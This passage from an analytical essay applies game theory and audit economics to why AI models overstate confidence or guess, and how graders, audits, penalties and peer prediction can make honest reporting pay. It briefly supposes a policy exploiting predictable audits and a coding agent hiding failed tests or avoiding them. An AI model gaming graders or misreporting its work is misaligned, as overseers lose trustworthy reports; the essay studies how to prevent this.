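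### Simple learners in the Crawford–Sobel game

Condorelli and Furlan tested what happens when both sides learn from scratch. They used the game from the second view, in which the sender wants the receiver's action to be higher than the true state by a bias *b*. The state was one of six numbers from 0 to 1, and the sender had six messages and the receiver eleven actions. Each side kept a table of estimated payoffs, mostly chose what looked best, and experimented less over time. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels between 0 and 0.5.

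Every simulation converged, most of them to an equilibrium. In the rest, neither side could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response. Messages carried less information as the bias grew. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative, and reducing experimentation more slowly brought them closer to the most informative one. Above a bias of 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this version of the game.

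So two tables of numbers, with no model of each other, can reproduce much of what theory predicts for rational players. This is good evidence for the main reply to the fourth view. But in one variant, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the messages, and Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation.

Calvano and colleagues get a different answer with a biased sender and a receiver who is always up to date. They prove that, with enough bias and a little experimentation, learning never settles on any equilibrium. In their simulations, the sender used one message, or a few, for all high states. In each lower state, the sender kept switching to the message for a higher state, so every message came to indicate lower and lower states. Eventually the sender used the lowest message in hardly any state, and the receiver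 came to read it as neutral. The sender then began using it for states near the middle, and the cycle started again.

At biases of 0.1 and 0.2, both sides did better on average during these cycles than in the best equilibrium. The messages were inflated but still informative, because the receiver kept track of their current meanings. Someone who relied on earlier meanings would have read them as overconfident.

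The two studies differ in how the receiver adapts and in whether experimentation ever stops, so it isn't clear which difference matters more. Neither covers the running example, where the sender wants the highest possible grade whatever the truth. Condorelli and Furlan also started with meaningless messages, which they had to relabel afterwards to compare runs. Their experiment can therefore show information being lost, but not a policy overclaiming in a language its audience already understands.

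### No single probability to report

In every model so far, the sender has one private number *p*, and a report is honest if it matches *p*. A language model may have no such number. The probability it gives to the words of its answer, the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer, and the percentage it states when asked can all differ. Rewording the question may change each of them. If a language model reports 80% for one phrasing and 60% for another, it isn't obvious which report, if either, is dishonest.

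The best reply is that the scoring argument works without a private belief. Questions and phrasings can be divided into groups that the policy treats alike. If the policy is right on a fraction *p* of one group and always reports *r* there, its average Brier penalty on that group follows the earlier formula, except that *p* is now a frequency that an outside observer could measure. If both phrasings produce answers that are right 70% of the time, training on the Brier score moves the 80% and 60% reports to 70%. The argument and the running example require only that the policy differ internally between questions it tends to get right and questions it tends to get wrong.

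Unverifiable grading also keeps the same meaning, since the score still depends on *r* and ignores *p*. The reply helps less with honesty, because it lets a grader reward calibration within each group but doesn't establish any fact about what the policy "really" believes. Remedies that penalise departures from a private reference point have the same problem, because a developer must first choose which internal number counts as the reference.

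### Language models in the Crawford–Sobel game

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put language models in the sender's role. The prompt gave the model its bias, the payoff rule and the state (a number between 0 and 1), and asked for a single message. They tested eight models at five bias levels, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt wording. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff, and others stressed honesty. Including later additions, the study used 39,569 model calls.

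The researchers compared the messages with the most informative equilibrium, in which the sender reveals only which interval contains the state. They counted a model as over-revealing if its messages separated more intervals than the equilibrium allows. Their second measure was normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the messages carry no information about the state and 1 if they reveal which of 20 equal bins it falls in. A model over-revealed on this measure if its score was more than 0.05 above the equilibrium's.

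| Bias | Intervals in the equilibrium | Information in the equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The last column leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its calls. The messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as messages in the equilibrium would. Telling a model to maximise its payoff made almost no difference. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

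Four of the eight models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3) were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They behaved like the others until the prompt included the number of intervals in the equilibrium. They then gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did.

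This doesn't show that the reasoning models worked out the equilibrium. When the prompt gave a number of intervals too high for any equilibrium, only Gemini 3.5 Flash still regularly stated the true intervals, in 9% to 35% of its messages. The others may have been recalling a standard formula and filling in the number they were given.

The failure to play the equilibrium is weaker support for the fourth view than it first appears, because playing it would have increased the sender's loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages with a statistical decoder fitted to each model's own reports, so it learned to subtract the bias. With that receiver and a bias of 0.12, the sender's loss is 0.0144 if it reveals everything and 0.0496 if it sends the equilibrium messages. The hint about intervals increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The researchers acknowledge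 that their results don't show what these models would do where vagueness is advantageous.

The models' strategy is also close to the best response to a receiver who takes every number at face value. With such a receiver, stating the true number plus the bias gets the sender exactly the action it wants, except near the top of the scale. The results therefore fit a player who expects a credulous receiver as well as they fit a habit of adding two numbers that appear in the prompt. Nobody trained the models on the game's payoffs either, so the benchmark measures their existing behavior and doesn't show what they would have learned from those payoffs.

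Smaller models can depart from the theory in ways that no belief about the other player would justify. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play repeated two-player games. Without messages, the models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time. In one game, the same action is better whatever the other player does, yet in 591 of 600 pairings of Qwen 2.5 7B with itself, both copies switched actions every round.

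Letting the players exchange one non-binding sentence before each round reduced switching to 18.9%. These sentences described intentions rather than reporting private information, and the models again had no training on the payoffs. Still, anyone who assumes that a language model will find even a dominant strategy from a description of the game needs to check that for the model they are using.

### After the grades stop

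Once training ends, the policy keeps acting but usually gets no more grades that change it. *Two notions of a goal* makes this point about any agent with a training cut-off, and contrasts such agents with people, who go on learning while they act. A player that had overstated its confidence to a credulous grader would stop when it met a user who checked every answer and penalised mistakes, but a policy with fixed weights may go on saying "sure" to that user indefinitely. Fixed weights can also help, because a policy that learned honest reports from a careful grader may keep giving them to users who would believe anything.

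Suppose a policy was trained on arithmetic with a grader who checked every answer, and on history with a grader who checked none. A chemist then asks it a question and plans to test the answer in the laboratory. That plan would give a player in a game a reason to be honest, but the policy's report depends on whether its weights process the question more like arithmetic or more like history, which a payoff table doesn't show.

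Two replies to this view have some force. First, grading resumes when developers use ratings from deployment to train or choose the next version, so selection continues across versions even though each is fixed. Second, models can respond to incentives without further training if the prompt describes them. In the delegation game of Arghal and colleagues, a model claimed more confidence once it could gain from doing so, and the senders in the Crawford–Sobel benchmark adjusted their reports to the stated bias. But those prompts described the payoffs explicitly, whereas users rarely mention who will check the answer or what would happen if it were wrong.

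## Which facts must be checked for "I don't know" to pay

The first view is that graders should penalise wrong answers, and the second is that graders often can't tell which answers are wrong. Both take the truth of the answer as the fact to check. Backus and Little (2020) argue in *I Don't Know* that this can be the wrong fact to check if the aim is to get experts to admit ignorance. In their main model, finding out later whether an expert was right never makes "I don't know" worth saying, but finding out whether anyone could have answered the question often does.

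### Experts who want to look competent

Their example is the head of an environmental agency who must decide how strictly to regulate a chemical. She asks an expert whether it is harmful, and she is uncertain about three independent things:

- whether the chemical is harmful
- whether the expert is good or bad, where a share *C* of experts are good
- whether the question is answerable, meaning that existing research settles it, which has probability *A*

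A good expert learns the truth if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it isn't. A bad expert learns neither the truth nor whether the question is answerable. So an expert without an answer may be a bad one, or a good one facing an unanswerable question.

The expert says "harmful", "harmless" or "I don't know", and the agency head sets the regulation. She may then learn more before forming a belief about whether the expert is good. The expert wants that belief, a number between 0 and 1, to be as high as possible. He may also care slightly about good regulation, but he has no bias towards strict or lax rules. His only reason to mislead her is that ignorance would make him look incompetent.

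### Four kinds of checking

The agency head might later learn nothing, or learn whether the chemical was harmful (state validation), whether the question was answerable (difficulty validation), or both. Suppose that half of experts are good, 40% of questions are answerable, and harm is as likely as not. If she expects honesty, the share of good experts among those who say "I don't know" is

*u* = *C*(1 − *A*) / (1 − *CA*) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

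The table gives the reputation that an expert without an answer can expect from each message.

| What she learns later | Bad expert, "I don't know" | Bad expert, guess | Good expert, "I don't know" | Good expert, guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Whether the chemical was harmful | 0.375 | 0.69 | 0.375 | 0.69 |
| Whether the question was answerable | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
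| Both | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the decision maker learns none of the facts, she cannot tell a guess from knowledge, so experts stop reporting honestly. In the kind of equilibrium that Backus and Little use, an expert who cares only about reputation then conveys no information.

State validation catches half of the guesses, but a wrong guess leaves the expert with a reputation of *u* = 0.375, the same as saying "I don't know". A right guess gives a reputation of 1. If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, the expected reputation from guessing is *p* + (1 − *p*)*u*, which is always more than *u*, so every expert without an answer guesses. The check still helps a little because experts who know the answer now report it, although the guesses make their reports less informative.

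Difficulty validation affects good and bad uninformed experts differently. A good expert who finds that the research settles nothing knows that the check will confirm this. Saying "I don't know" leaves his reputation at its starting value of 0.5, whereas claiming an answer would expose him. A bad expert takes a risk either way. If he says "I don't know" and the question was answerable, the check reveals that he is bad, because a good expert would have had the answer. If he guesses and the question was unanswerable, the check reveals that he was pretending.

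Guessing therefore tempts bad experts more when more questions are answerable. Backus and Little prove that everyone can be honest if and only if

*A* ≤ *C* / (1 + *C*)

If half of experts are good, the limit is one third. When 40% of questions are answerable, good experts are still honest in equilibrium, and bad ones say "I don't know" 80% of the time. Once two thirds of questions are answerable, bad experts always guess, so anyone who admits ignorance must be good.

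Making more questions answerable can therefore lower the average score. If the share of answerable questions rises from a third to a half, good experts know more, but bad experts go from always admitting ignorance to admitting it half the time. The average score falls from 0.792 to 0.781, on a scale where perfect regulation scores 1.

Difficulty validation alone can't show whether "harmful" or "harmless" is correct, so an informed expert who cared only about reputation would have no reason to give the right answer. Even a tiny concern for good regulation fixes this, and so does checking both facts. With both checks, a guess is rewarded only if the question was answerable and the guess was right. Full honesty is then possible whenever *A* is at most *C*/(*C* + *p*), which raises the limit in the example from a third to a half.

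### What a wrong answer reveals

The result for state validation depends on what the agency head believes after a wrong answer. If every expert is honest, nobody gives a wrong answer, so under perfect Bayesian equilibrium she could assume that only bad experts guess. A wrong answer would then reduce the expert's reputation to 0, and honesty could be an equilibrium under state validation whenever *u* is at least *p*. In the example, *u* is 0.375 and *p* is 0.5, so this condition isn't met. It would be met if 80% of experts were good, which would raise *u* to 0.71.

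Backus and Little rule this belief out with a stricter concept, Markov sequential equilibrium. It requires two experts to use the same strategy if every message has the same expected payoff for both. Beliefs after an unexpected message must also be a limit of the beliefs such strategies produce. Under state validation, a bad expert is exactly as likely to guess right as a good expert facing an unanswerable question. The two must therefore guess equally often, so a wrong answer shows only that the expert didn't know the answer.

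One defence of this restriction is that each expert may have a tiny random reason, unrelated to competence, to prefer one message. The two kinds of expert would then guess equally often. But as Backus and Little acknowledge, the restriction applies only when the payoffs are exactly equal, and a slight difference could allow many more equilibria. It is also doubtful that weaker and stronger language models would guess equally often, because two models with identical incentives may guess at different rates after different training. If weaker models do guess more often, a wrong answer can reasonably be treated as a sign of weakness.

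Even so, a reputation can't fall below zero. In the example, if a wrong answer proved incompetence, a guess would still be worth 0.5 on average, compared with 0.375 for "I don't know".

### Graders who commit and graders who infer

This seems to contradict the case for error penalties, which need only a check of whether the answer is right. The two results differ in how the grader arrives at the score for a wrong answer. The agency head's score is her belief about the expert, so a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0.375. Subtracting 0.375 and dividing by 0.625 turns these scores into 1, 0 and 0. An evaluator who only infers competence therefore uses the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing, even without choosing it.

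A grader who commits to a scoring rule in advance can give a wrong answer a negative score, which she couldn't do if the score were her belief about the expert's competence. In the example, "I don't know" scores 0.375, so a wrong answer has to score −0.25 to make a coin-flip guess no better, since the average of 1 and −0.25 is 0.375. She will sometimes have to deduct points from a good expert who guessed on an unanswerable question, even though the mistake gives her no reason to think less of him than if he had abstained.

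A leaderboard with a published scoring script is a committed grader. It can deduct points for an error regardless of what the error implies about the model. But readers can ignore the score and rank the models by accuracy, which removes the penalty. A leaderboard based on people's votes is not committed, because each voter picks whichever answer seems better informed.

Human raters mostly infer how much to deduct for an error, unless written guidelines tell them. A frozen reward model's scoring is fixed, but it learned that scoring from raters, so if they treated a wrong answer no more harshly than "I don't know", the reward model will do the same.

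Commitment also makes difficulty more useful. In the running example, suppose the grader can't check any answers but later learns which questions were easy. She gives 1 point for "sure" on an easy question, 0 for "sure" on a hard one and 0.5 for any "unsure". Honest reporting averages 0.75, while always saying "sure" or always saying "unsure" averages 0.5. The second view's impossibility result still holds for scores based on the report alone, but difficulty gives the grader indirect evidence of how likely an answer is to be right. However, a policy could answer every easy question wrongly and still average 0.75 with the same reports, so this score can only supplement a check on the answers.

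Checking whether a question is too hard to answer is sometimes easier than checking the answer. An archivist may know that a fire destroyed a town's birth records without knowing when anyone in the town was born. To check difficulty, Backus and Little suggest peer review, or asking some experts only whether the evidence on a question is solid. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Backus and Little (2018) also suggest that companies have experts managed by other experts, who can recognise an unanswerable question. A developer could ask a second model whether an answer can be found, but that model's reports would need checking too.

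### An experiment on reputation

Backus and Little's expert knows how competent he is, but the expert in Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen's 2006 model of reputational cheap talk does not. He receives a signal that may be worthless and makes a report. After seeing the outcome, an evaluator judges how good the signal was, and the expert wants a favourable judgement. If the signal points to an unlikely outcome, he has reason to doubt it and may report the likely outcome instead.

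*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) reports a laboratory test of this with 94 participants. Each ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core. In one urn the shell and core always matched, and in the other the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. A reporter saw only the shell and reported blue or orange. An evaluator saw the report and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter's pay was proportional to that estimate. Most cores were blue, and the only lie the rules allowed was to report blue after seeing orange.

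When 60% of cores are blue, a core under an orange shell still has a two-thirds chance of being orange. If the evaluator trusts every report, telling the truth leads to an average estimate of 0.44 and lying leads to 0.22. When 80% of cores are blue, a core under an orange shell is more likely to be blue, and lying leads to the higher average estimate, 0.38 compared with 0.29. Truthful reporting can therefore be an equilibrium at 60% but not at 80%.

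Once they had some experience, reporters told the truth 49% of the time at 60% and 37% of the time at 80%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but people lied about half the time even at 60%, where honesty could have been an equilibrium. Only about 15% of reporters were mostly honest at 60% and mostly dishonest at 80%, as the theory predicts. Around 30% were mostly honest in both conditions, and 41% mostly lied in both.

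Evaluators didn't adjust well to the more frequent lying at 80%. They should have read less into whether a blue report was accurate, but the gap between their average estimates for accurate and inaccurate blue reports grew from 19 to 26 percentage points. With computerised evaluators that trusted every report, reporters learned to tell the truth at 60%. So credulous evaluators can encourage honesty when they see the outcome and the expert is unsure enough about it, even though they reward inflated reports when nobody checks the answer.

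In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Nunnari advises evaluators to judge experts by how accurate they turn out to be, not by the advice itself. This is compatible with Backus and Little's result because nobody in the experiment could say "I don't know". Checking outcomes can improve the answers experts give without making them more willing to say they don't know.

### Choosing between an expert and a quack

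*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a rater's choice between two answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One speaker is an expert who knows the truth, and the other is a quack who knows nothing. Each names a number. The judge, who represents the rater, has her own estimate, which is off by at most *ε*, and picks the speaker she thinks is the expert. Both speakers want only to be picked. In the application to chatbots, the expert has access to the right source and the quack doesn't.

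In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the whole range. If only one number is within *ε* of the judge's estimate, she picks the speaker who named it. If both numbers are, each is equally likely to be true, and she has to favour the more extreme one. If she tossed a coin instead, the quack would stick to numbers near the middle, because those fit her estimate more often. With *ε* = 0.5, the judge can be certain who the expert is 58% of the time, and she picks the expert 79% of the time overall.

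The expert is honest because the truth always fits the judge's estimate, while a false number might not. The quack has to bluff because the setup gives it no way to say "I don't know". Saying so would presumably identify it as the quack and make it lose every time, whereas bluffing wins 21% of the time. Pairwise comparison can therefore sustain honest answers from a model that has the relevant information while encouraging a model without it to invent answers.

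Hörner and Onuchic prove that this judge couldn't pick the expert more often by committing to a rule in advance. She must always choose one speaker, so whatever one loses the other gains, and she can't penalise both. Hörner and Onuchic also note that if she could commit to rejecting both speakers in certain cases, she could identify the expert perfectly, though this relies on each speaker knowing which of them is the expert. Unlike the judge, a scoring rule with error penalties can give both answers negative scores if both are wrong.

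The model also predicts where invented answers will fall. If the judge starts out 60% confident that the quack is the expert, the quack avoids the most extreme third of the range. A chatbot's invented answers would then be more conventional if it had a good reputation than if it had a poor one. Hörner and Onuchic suggest ways to test this but report no data.

### Evidence that the sender can withhold but not forge

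A sender with evidence is in a different position. In a sales example from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the seller can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. Milgrom showed that a sceptical buyer can then learn everything the seller knows, as did Sanford Grossman in a similar argument the same year.

Suppose a policy has evidence about each of its answers that puts the probability of being right at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, each equally often. It wants the grader's estimate to be as high as possible. The reasoning, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls the unraveling argument, starts with the best news:

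1. If the policy never showed its evidence, the grader would estimate 0.6 for every answer. The policy does better by showing the evidence for 0.9 and 0.7.
2. Silence now means 0.5 or 0.3, which average 0.4, so the policy also shows the evidence for 0.5.
3. Silence now means 0.3, so hiding the last case gains nothing.

The grader learns every probability without penalties or commitment, as long as she assumes the worst when the policy withholds evidence. Inference alone is enough here because the policy can't fake good evidence, whereas it is too weak to deter guessing in Backus and Little's model. In laboratory versions of the game, though, receivers often aren't sceptical enough, and senders hide more than the theory predicts.

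### Nobody can prove ignorance

The argument also requires the grader to be sure that the policy has evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that they could release without harming the company. In his model, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it. Investors therefore can't assume that a silent manager has the worst news, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

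Suppose the policy has evidence with probability *k*, and the evidence puts the chance of being right anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If it has none, the chance is 0.5 on average. The policy shows its evidence only above a cutoff *x*, which equals the grader's estimate after silence. Solving for it gives

*x* = √(1 − *k*) / (1 + √(1 − *k*))

With *k* = 0.5 the cutoff is 0.41, so the policy hides the worst 41% of its evidence. With *k* = 0.99 it still hides the worst 9%. It discloses all of its evidence only when *k* = 1, meaning the grader is certain that evidence exists.

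Penalties for withholding evidence can reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models sellers who must compensate buyers in proportion to the overpayment if an investigation finds that they withheld information. In a wide range of cases, higher damages lead to less disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller stays silent, and this makes silence more attractive. The effect wouldn't carry over directly to training, where deducting points from a policy doesn't compensate its users.

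The receiver can also run her own test. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024), she announces a rough test before the sender decides whether to show evidence. If the pass mark is known, a sender just above it can stay silent and pass alongside much better ones. The best test therefore draws the pass mark at random from a middle range, so that a middling sender risks failing and prefers to show the evidence. The receiver does even better if she also commits to how she will reward disclosure and treat silence. Earlier work found that this commitment doesn't help her when she has no test of her own.

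### Proofs, tests and citations

Backus and Little (2018) say the closest precedent for their idea of difficulty is the uncertainty in Dye's model about what managers know. In both models, the receiver wants to know whether the sender could have had an answer. For a language model, this depends on what kind of evidence can come with the answer.

A computer-checked proof is the clearest case of an answer the grader can verify. But when there is no proof, the grader can't tell whether the policy ran out of time or found a counterexample and didn't report it.

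Passing tests are good evidence that software works, at least in the cases they cover. A coding agent that ran the tests and saw them fail could claim that it had no way to run them, which is Dye's problem. A complete log of the agent's commands, which the agent can't edit, would rule out this excuse by showing whether it ran the tests. The agent might then avoid running tests that it expects to fail. In Escudé's model, a sender who can prove sufficiently good news reveals everything it has learned, but can still choose what not to learn. A developer can deal with this by requiring particular tests.

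Citations are weaker evidence. A grader can check that a source exists and supports the claim, but a policy might cite the one source that agrees with it and omit two that don't. The grader usually can't tell whether the policy found other sources, so she can't infer from their absence that it is hiding unfavorable ones.

Many answers, such as forecasts and half-remembered dates, can't include evidence of this kind. Sometimes a policy can still prove that a question has no findable answer by showing that the premise is false or that the relevant records no longer exist. The grader can then check "I don't know" as a claim. No such proof exists when other models could answer the question and this one can't. Admitting ignorance then reveals a real weakness, and the grader can make it worthwhile only by committing to a lower score for the wrong answers she catches.

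## How many audits and how large a penalty honest reports need

On the second view, changing the scores can't help with answers that nobody checks. But a grader can often check a few answers, and the threat of a check may keep the other reports honest too. This depends on how often she checks and how heavily she penalizes a wrong "sure" when she finds one.

In the running example, the credulous grader gives 0.9 for "sure" and 0.4 for "unsure". Suppose she now audits each "sure" answer with probability *a*, and gives −*L* instead of 0.9 if she finds that the answer is wrong. A right answer keeps its 0.9. If the answer is right with probability *p*, "sure" earns on average

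0.9 − (1 − *p*)*D*, where *D* = *a*(0.9 + *L*)

Here *D* is the average number of points that a wrong "sure" loses. On hard questions *p* is 0.4, so "unsure" is at least as good as "sure" when 0.6*D* is at least 0.5, which means *D* is at least 0.83. On easy questions *p* is 0.9, so the policy says "sure" as long as 0.1*D* is at most 0.5, which means *D* is at most 5.

| Share of "sure" answers audited | Smallest penalty *L* that works | Largest penalty *L* that works |
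|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 49 |
| 1% | 82 | 499 |

For any audit rate above zero, there is a penalty that works. *D* has an upper limit because an audit shows whether the answer is wrong, not whether the policy had good reason to be sure. An honest policy gets a tenth of the easy questions wrong and is penalized for the errors that the grader finds. Once *D* is above 5, it does better to say "unsure" every time. Between the limits, *D* sets a confidence threshold, much as an error penalty does. Saying "sure" does better than saying "unsure" when *p* is above 1 − 0.5/*D*, so *D* = 2 gives a threshold of 0.75.

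The grader doesn't need to audit "unsure" answers, since they earn 0.4 either way. An honest policy outputs "sure" on half the questions, so if she audits 10% of those answers, she checks one question in twenty.

### Mistaken auditors, capped penalties and predictable audits

Suppose the auditor passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. An honest "sure" on an easy question then has a 0.18 chance of being penalized per audit, up from 0.10, and the workable range for *D* shrinks from 0.83–5 to 0.86–2.8. With 30% errors of each kind, the range is 0.93–1.5. No workable range remains when the two error rates add up to 100%, because the audit result then doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Most of the narrowing comes from failing right answers, which makes honest confidence risky.

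These figures assume that the auditor's errors are random. If the policy can learn which wrong answers the auditor passes, it can report "sure" on those at no risk, however large the penalty is.

The lowest possible score determines the minimum audit rate. If that score is 0, the grader must audit at least 93% of "sure" answers. Lowering it to −1 reduces the minimum to 44%, and lowering it to −9 reduces the minimum to about 8%.

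Audits must also be hard to predict. Suppose the grader audits 18% of "sure" answers in mathematics and 2% in history. With equal numbers of each, she audits 10% overall. A penalty of 10 looks sufficient at that average rate, but it fails because the policy can recognise the subject. The average loss *D* is 1.96 in mathematics and 0.22 in history, so the policy reports honestly in mathematics and says "sure" on every history question. Honesty in history requires a penalty of at least 41, while any penalty above 27 makes the policy say "unsure" on every mathematics question. No single penalty works for both subjects, although a separate penalty for each would.

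### Auditing the claims that pay

Economists call this problem costly state verification, after Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In one version, a firm knows the return on its project, and investors can learn it only through an expensive audit. The firm would like to claim a low return so that it can pay them less. Townsend first considers contracts under which each possible report is either always audited or never audited. Under his assumptions, the best of these sets a fixed payment and requires an audit only when the firm reports a low return. This resembles an ordinary bond, where investors inspect the books only if the firm defaults. Unlike the firm, a policy gains by claiming too much, so by the same logic its reports of "sure" are the ones to audit.

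Townsend then shows that random audits can do better. Suppose the return is either 10 or 4, and an honest firm with a return of 10 keeps 4 after paying investors. If it instead claims a return of 4, it keeps 8 without an audit and nothing with one. Auditing half of all low claims is therefore enough to deter a firm that doesn't mind risk, because lying would leave it with 4 on average, no more than honesty does. Townsend adds that if punishment has no limit, the audit rate can apparently be as close to zero as investors like, but not zero.

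That conclusion depends on what the audit reveals. Townsend's investors learn the firm's actual return, so a harsher punishment doesn't hurt an honest firm. A grader learns only whether the answer was right, so she sometimes penalises a model that honestly reported high confidence but got the answer wrong.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies audits of people who claim benefits. In one example, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and an applicant caught making a false high claim loses 4. If the auditor checks a fraction *p* of high claims, a false one is worth 2 − 4*p* on average. Auditing a quarter of high claims lowers this to 1, the same as an honest low claim, and low claims need no audits. The paper assumes that indifferent applicants do whatever is worst for the auditor, so she has to audit slightly more than a quarter. With many levels of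 benefit and the same penalty for each, the required audit rate rises with the amount claimed.

Das and colleagues prove that a larger penalty never hurts the auditor. Their audits detect false claims without error, so the upper limit on *L* doesn't arise. In their model, the auditor may do best to tolerate some lying, in which case all applicants below a cutoff lie and those above it are honest. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) finds a related pattern for a principal who can check only a fixed number of people. The best mechanism uses a cutoff on the reported type to target random audits, and also distorts how much people receive.

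When every successful lie earns the same amount, the auditor should check all suspicious reports at the same rate. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) analyses an agency that gives a benefit to everyone whose score, based partly on self-reported facts, passes a threshold. The benefit is worth 1, and a liar who is caught loses it and pays a fine *c*. Lying has no expected gain once the audit rate reaches 1/(1 + *c*), which is 20% for a fine of 4. If the agency audited some profitable lies less often, applicants would tell those instead. Without audits, honesty is possible only if the score doesn't depend on anything applicants report.

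Estornell and colleagues also show that finding the agency's best audit policy is NP-hard in general, because the policy should skip people who couldn't have gained by lying, and those people can be hard to identify. Deciding whether any audit policy can make everyone honest is #P-hard, even with two applicants. Nobody knows a fast general method for either kind of problem. These are worst-case results, though, and a grader can avoid the first problem by auditing every "sure" answer at the same rate and accepting some unnecessary checks.

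### Comparing reports with each other

Audits are expensive, so a grader might compare several reports on the same question instead. Peer prediction rewards people for how well their reports match or predict those of others. If everyone else reports carefully and honestly, a careful and honest report is the best way to match them.

The weakness is that people can also give matching reports without looking at the question. Suppose two models judge whether answers are right. Half the answers are right, and a careful judge classifies each one correctly with probability 0.8. One peer-prediction method takes how often the judges' verdicts match on the same answer and subtracts how often they would match if each judged a different, unrelated answer.

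| What both judges do | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement minus chance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Always say "right" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Say "right" when the answer sounds confident (half do) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When two judges are rewarded simply for agreeing, they score higher by always saying "right" than by doing honest work. This is an uninformative equilibrium, since neither judge gains by changing alone. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance removes this reward, but judging by tone still scores higher than judging by truth, even if tone and truth are unrelated.

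Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. They consider methods that use only people's reports and require no advance knowledge of how those reports vary. No such method can guarantee that honest evaluation is the best equilibrium for everyone, because it can't distinguish the signal the grader wants from one that everyone can easily observe. If careful evaluation also takes effort, every such method has cases in which all participants prefer to coordinate on the easily observed signal.

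Gao and colleagues then add trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants in a class where students grade one another. With probability *p*, the mechanism checks a student's report against a trusted one. For the remaining reports, the researchers compare a constant reward with a peer-prediction score.

The judges show how much this choice can matter. Let the trusted evaluator always be right and let careful judging cost 0.03 points of effort. On a checked answer, care earns 0.3 and judging by tone earns 0 on average. With constant pay elsewhere, care is worthwhile if 0.3*p* is at least 0.03, so the grader has to check 10% of answers. If she uses peer prediction for the rest, careful judges earn more than judges who follow tone only if

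0.3*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) − 0.03 ≥ 0.5(1 − *p*)

which requires her to check about 56%. Most of the checks go towards cancelling the reward that peer prediction gives for agreeing about tone.

Gao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that when there are no checks and effort is no burden, everyone prefers the careless equilibrium to the honest one. Then peer prediction needs at least as many checks to make honesty the preferred equilibrium as constant pay needs to make it a dominant strategy. The result covers every peer-prediction method they know of that works without advance knowledge, provided participants share a suitable signal that takes little effort to observe. For some of these methods, it also requires a symmetric scoring rule.

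*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the broader conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It measures a method by the share of tasks that plain spot-checking would have to cover to motivate effort equally well. In simulations with 50 workers and 500 tasks, scoring workers on simple agreement with each other did better than checking 60% of tasks when the aim was moderately high effort. Workers competed for payments based on their rank, and those who made no effort reported independent noise. In Gao and colleagues' model, by contrast, careless workers all see the same low-effort signal, and the payment for a checked report is fixed, so the designer can't offset fewer checks with higher stakes.

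The choice of formula matters less than which assumption holds. Xu and colleagues themselves note that people who label chatbot answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds more easily than whether it is true. Judges built from similar language models are likely to rely on the same cues, which supports Gao and colleagues' warning.

### Constant pay without an audit

Gao and colleagues' constant payment also suggests a way to avoid large penalties. The running example needs them because the grader pays 0.5 more for "sure" on every answer she doesn't audit, and the penalty has to outweigh that payment. Suppose she instead gives 0.5 for every answer she doesn't audit. When she audits, she uses the earlier checking grader's scores: 1 for a right "sure", 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "unsure". The average advantage of "sure" is then

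*a*(*p* − 0.5)

This is positive on easy questions and negative on hard ones at any audit rate above zero, even without negative scores. But at an audit rate of 10%, "unsure" earns only 0.01 more than "sure" on hard questions, a tenth of the difference under full checking. In the simple training model from the fourth view, the policy would take about ten times as many steps to switch.

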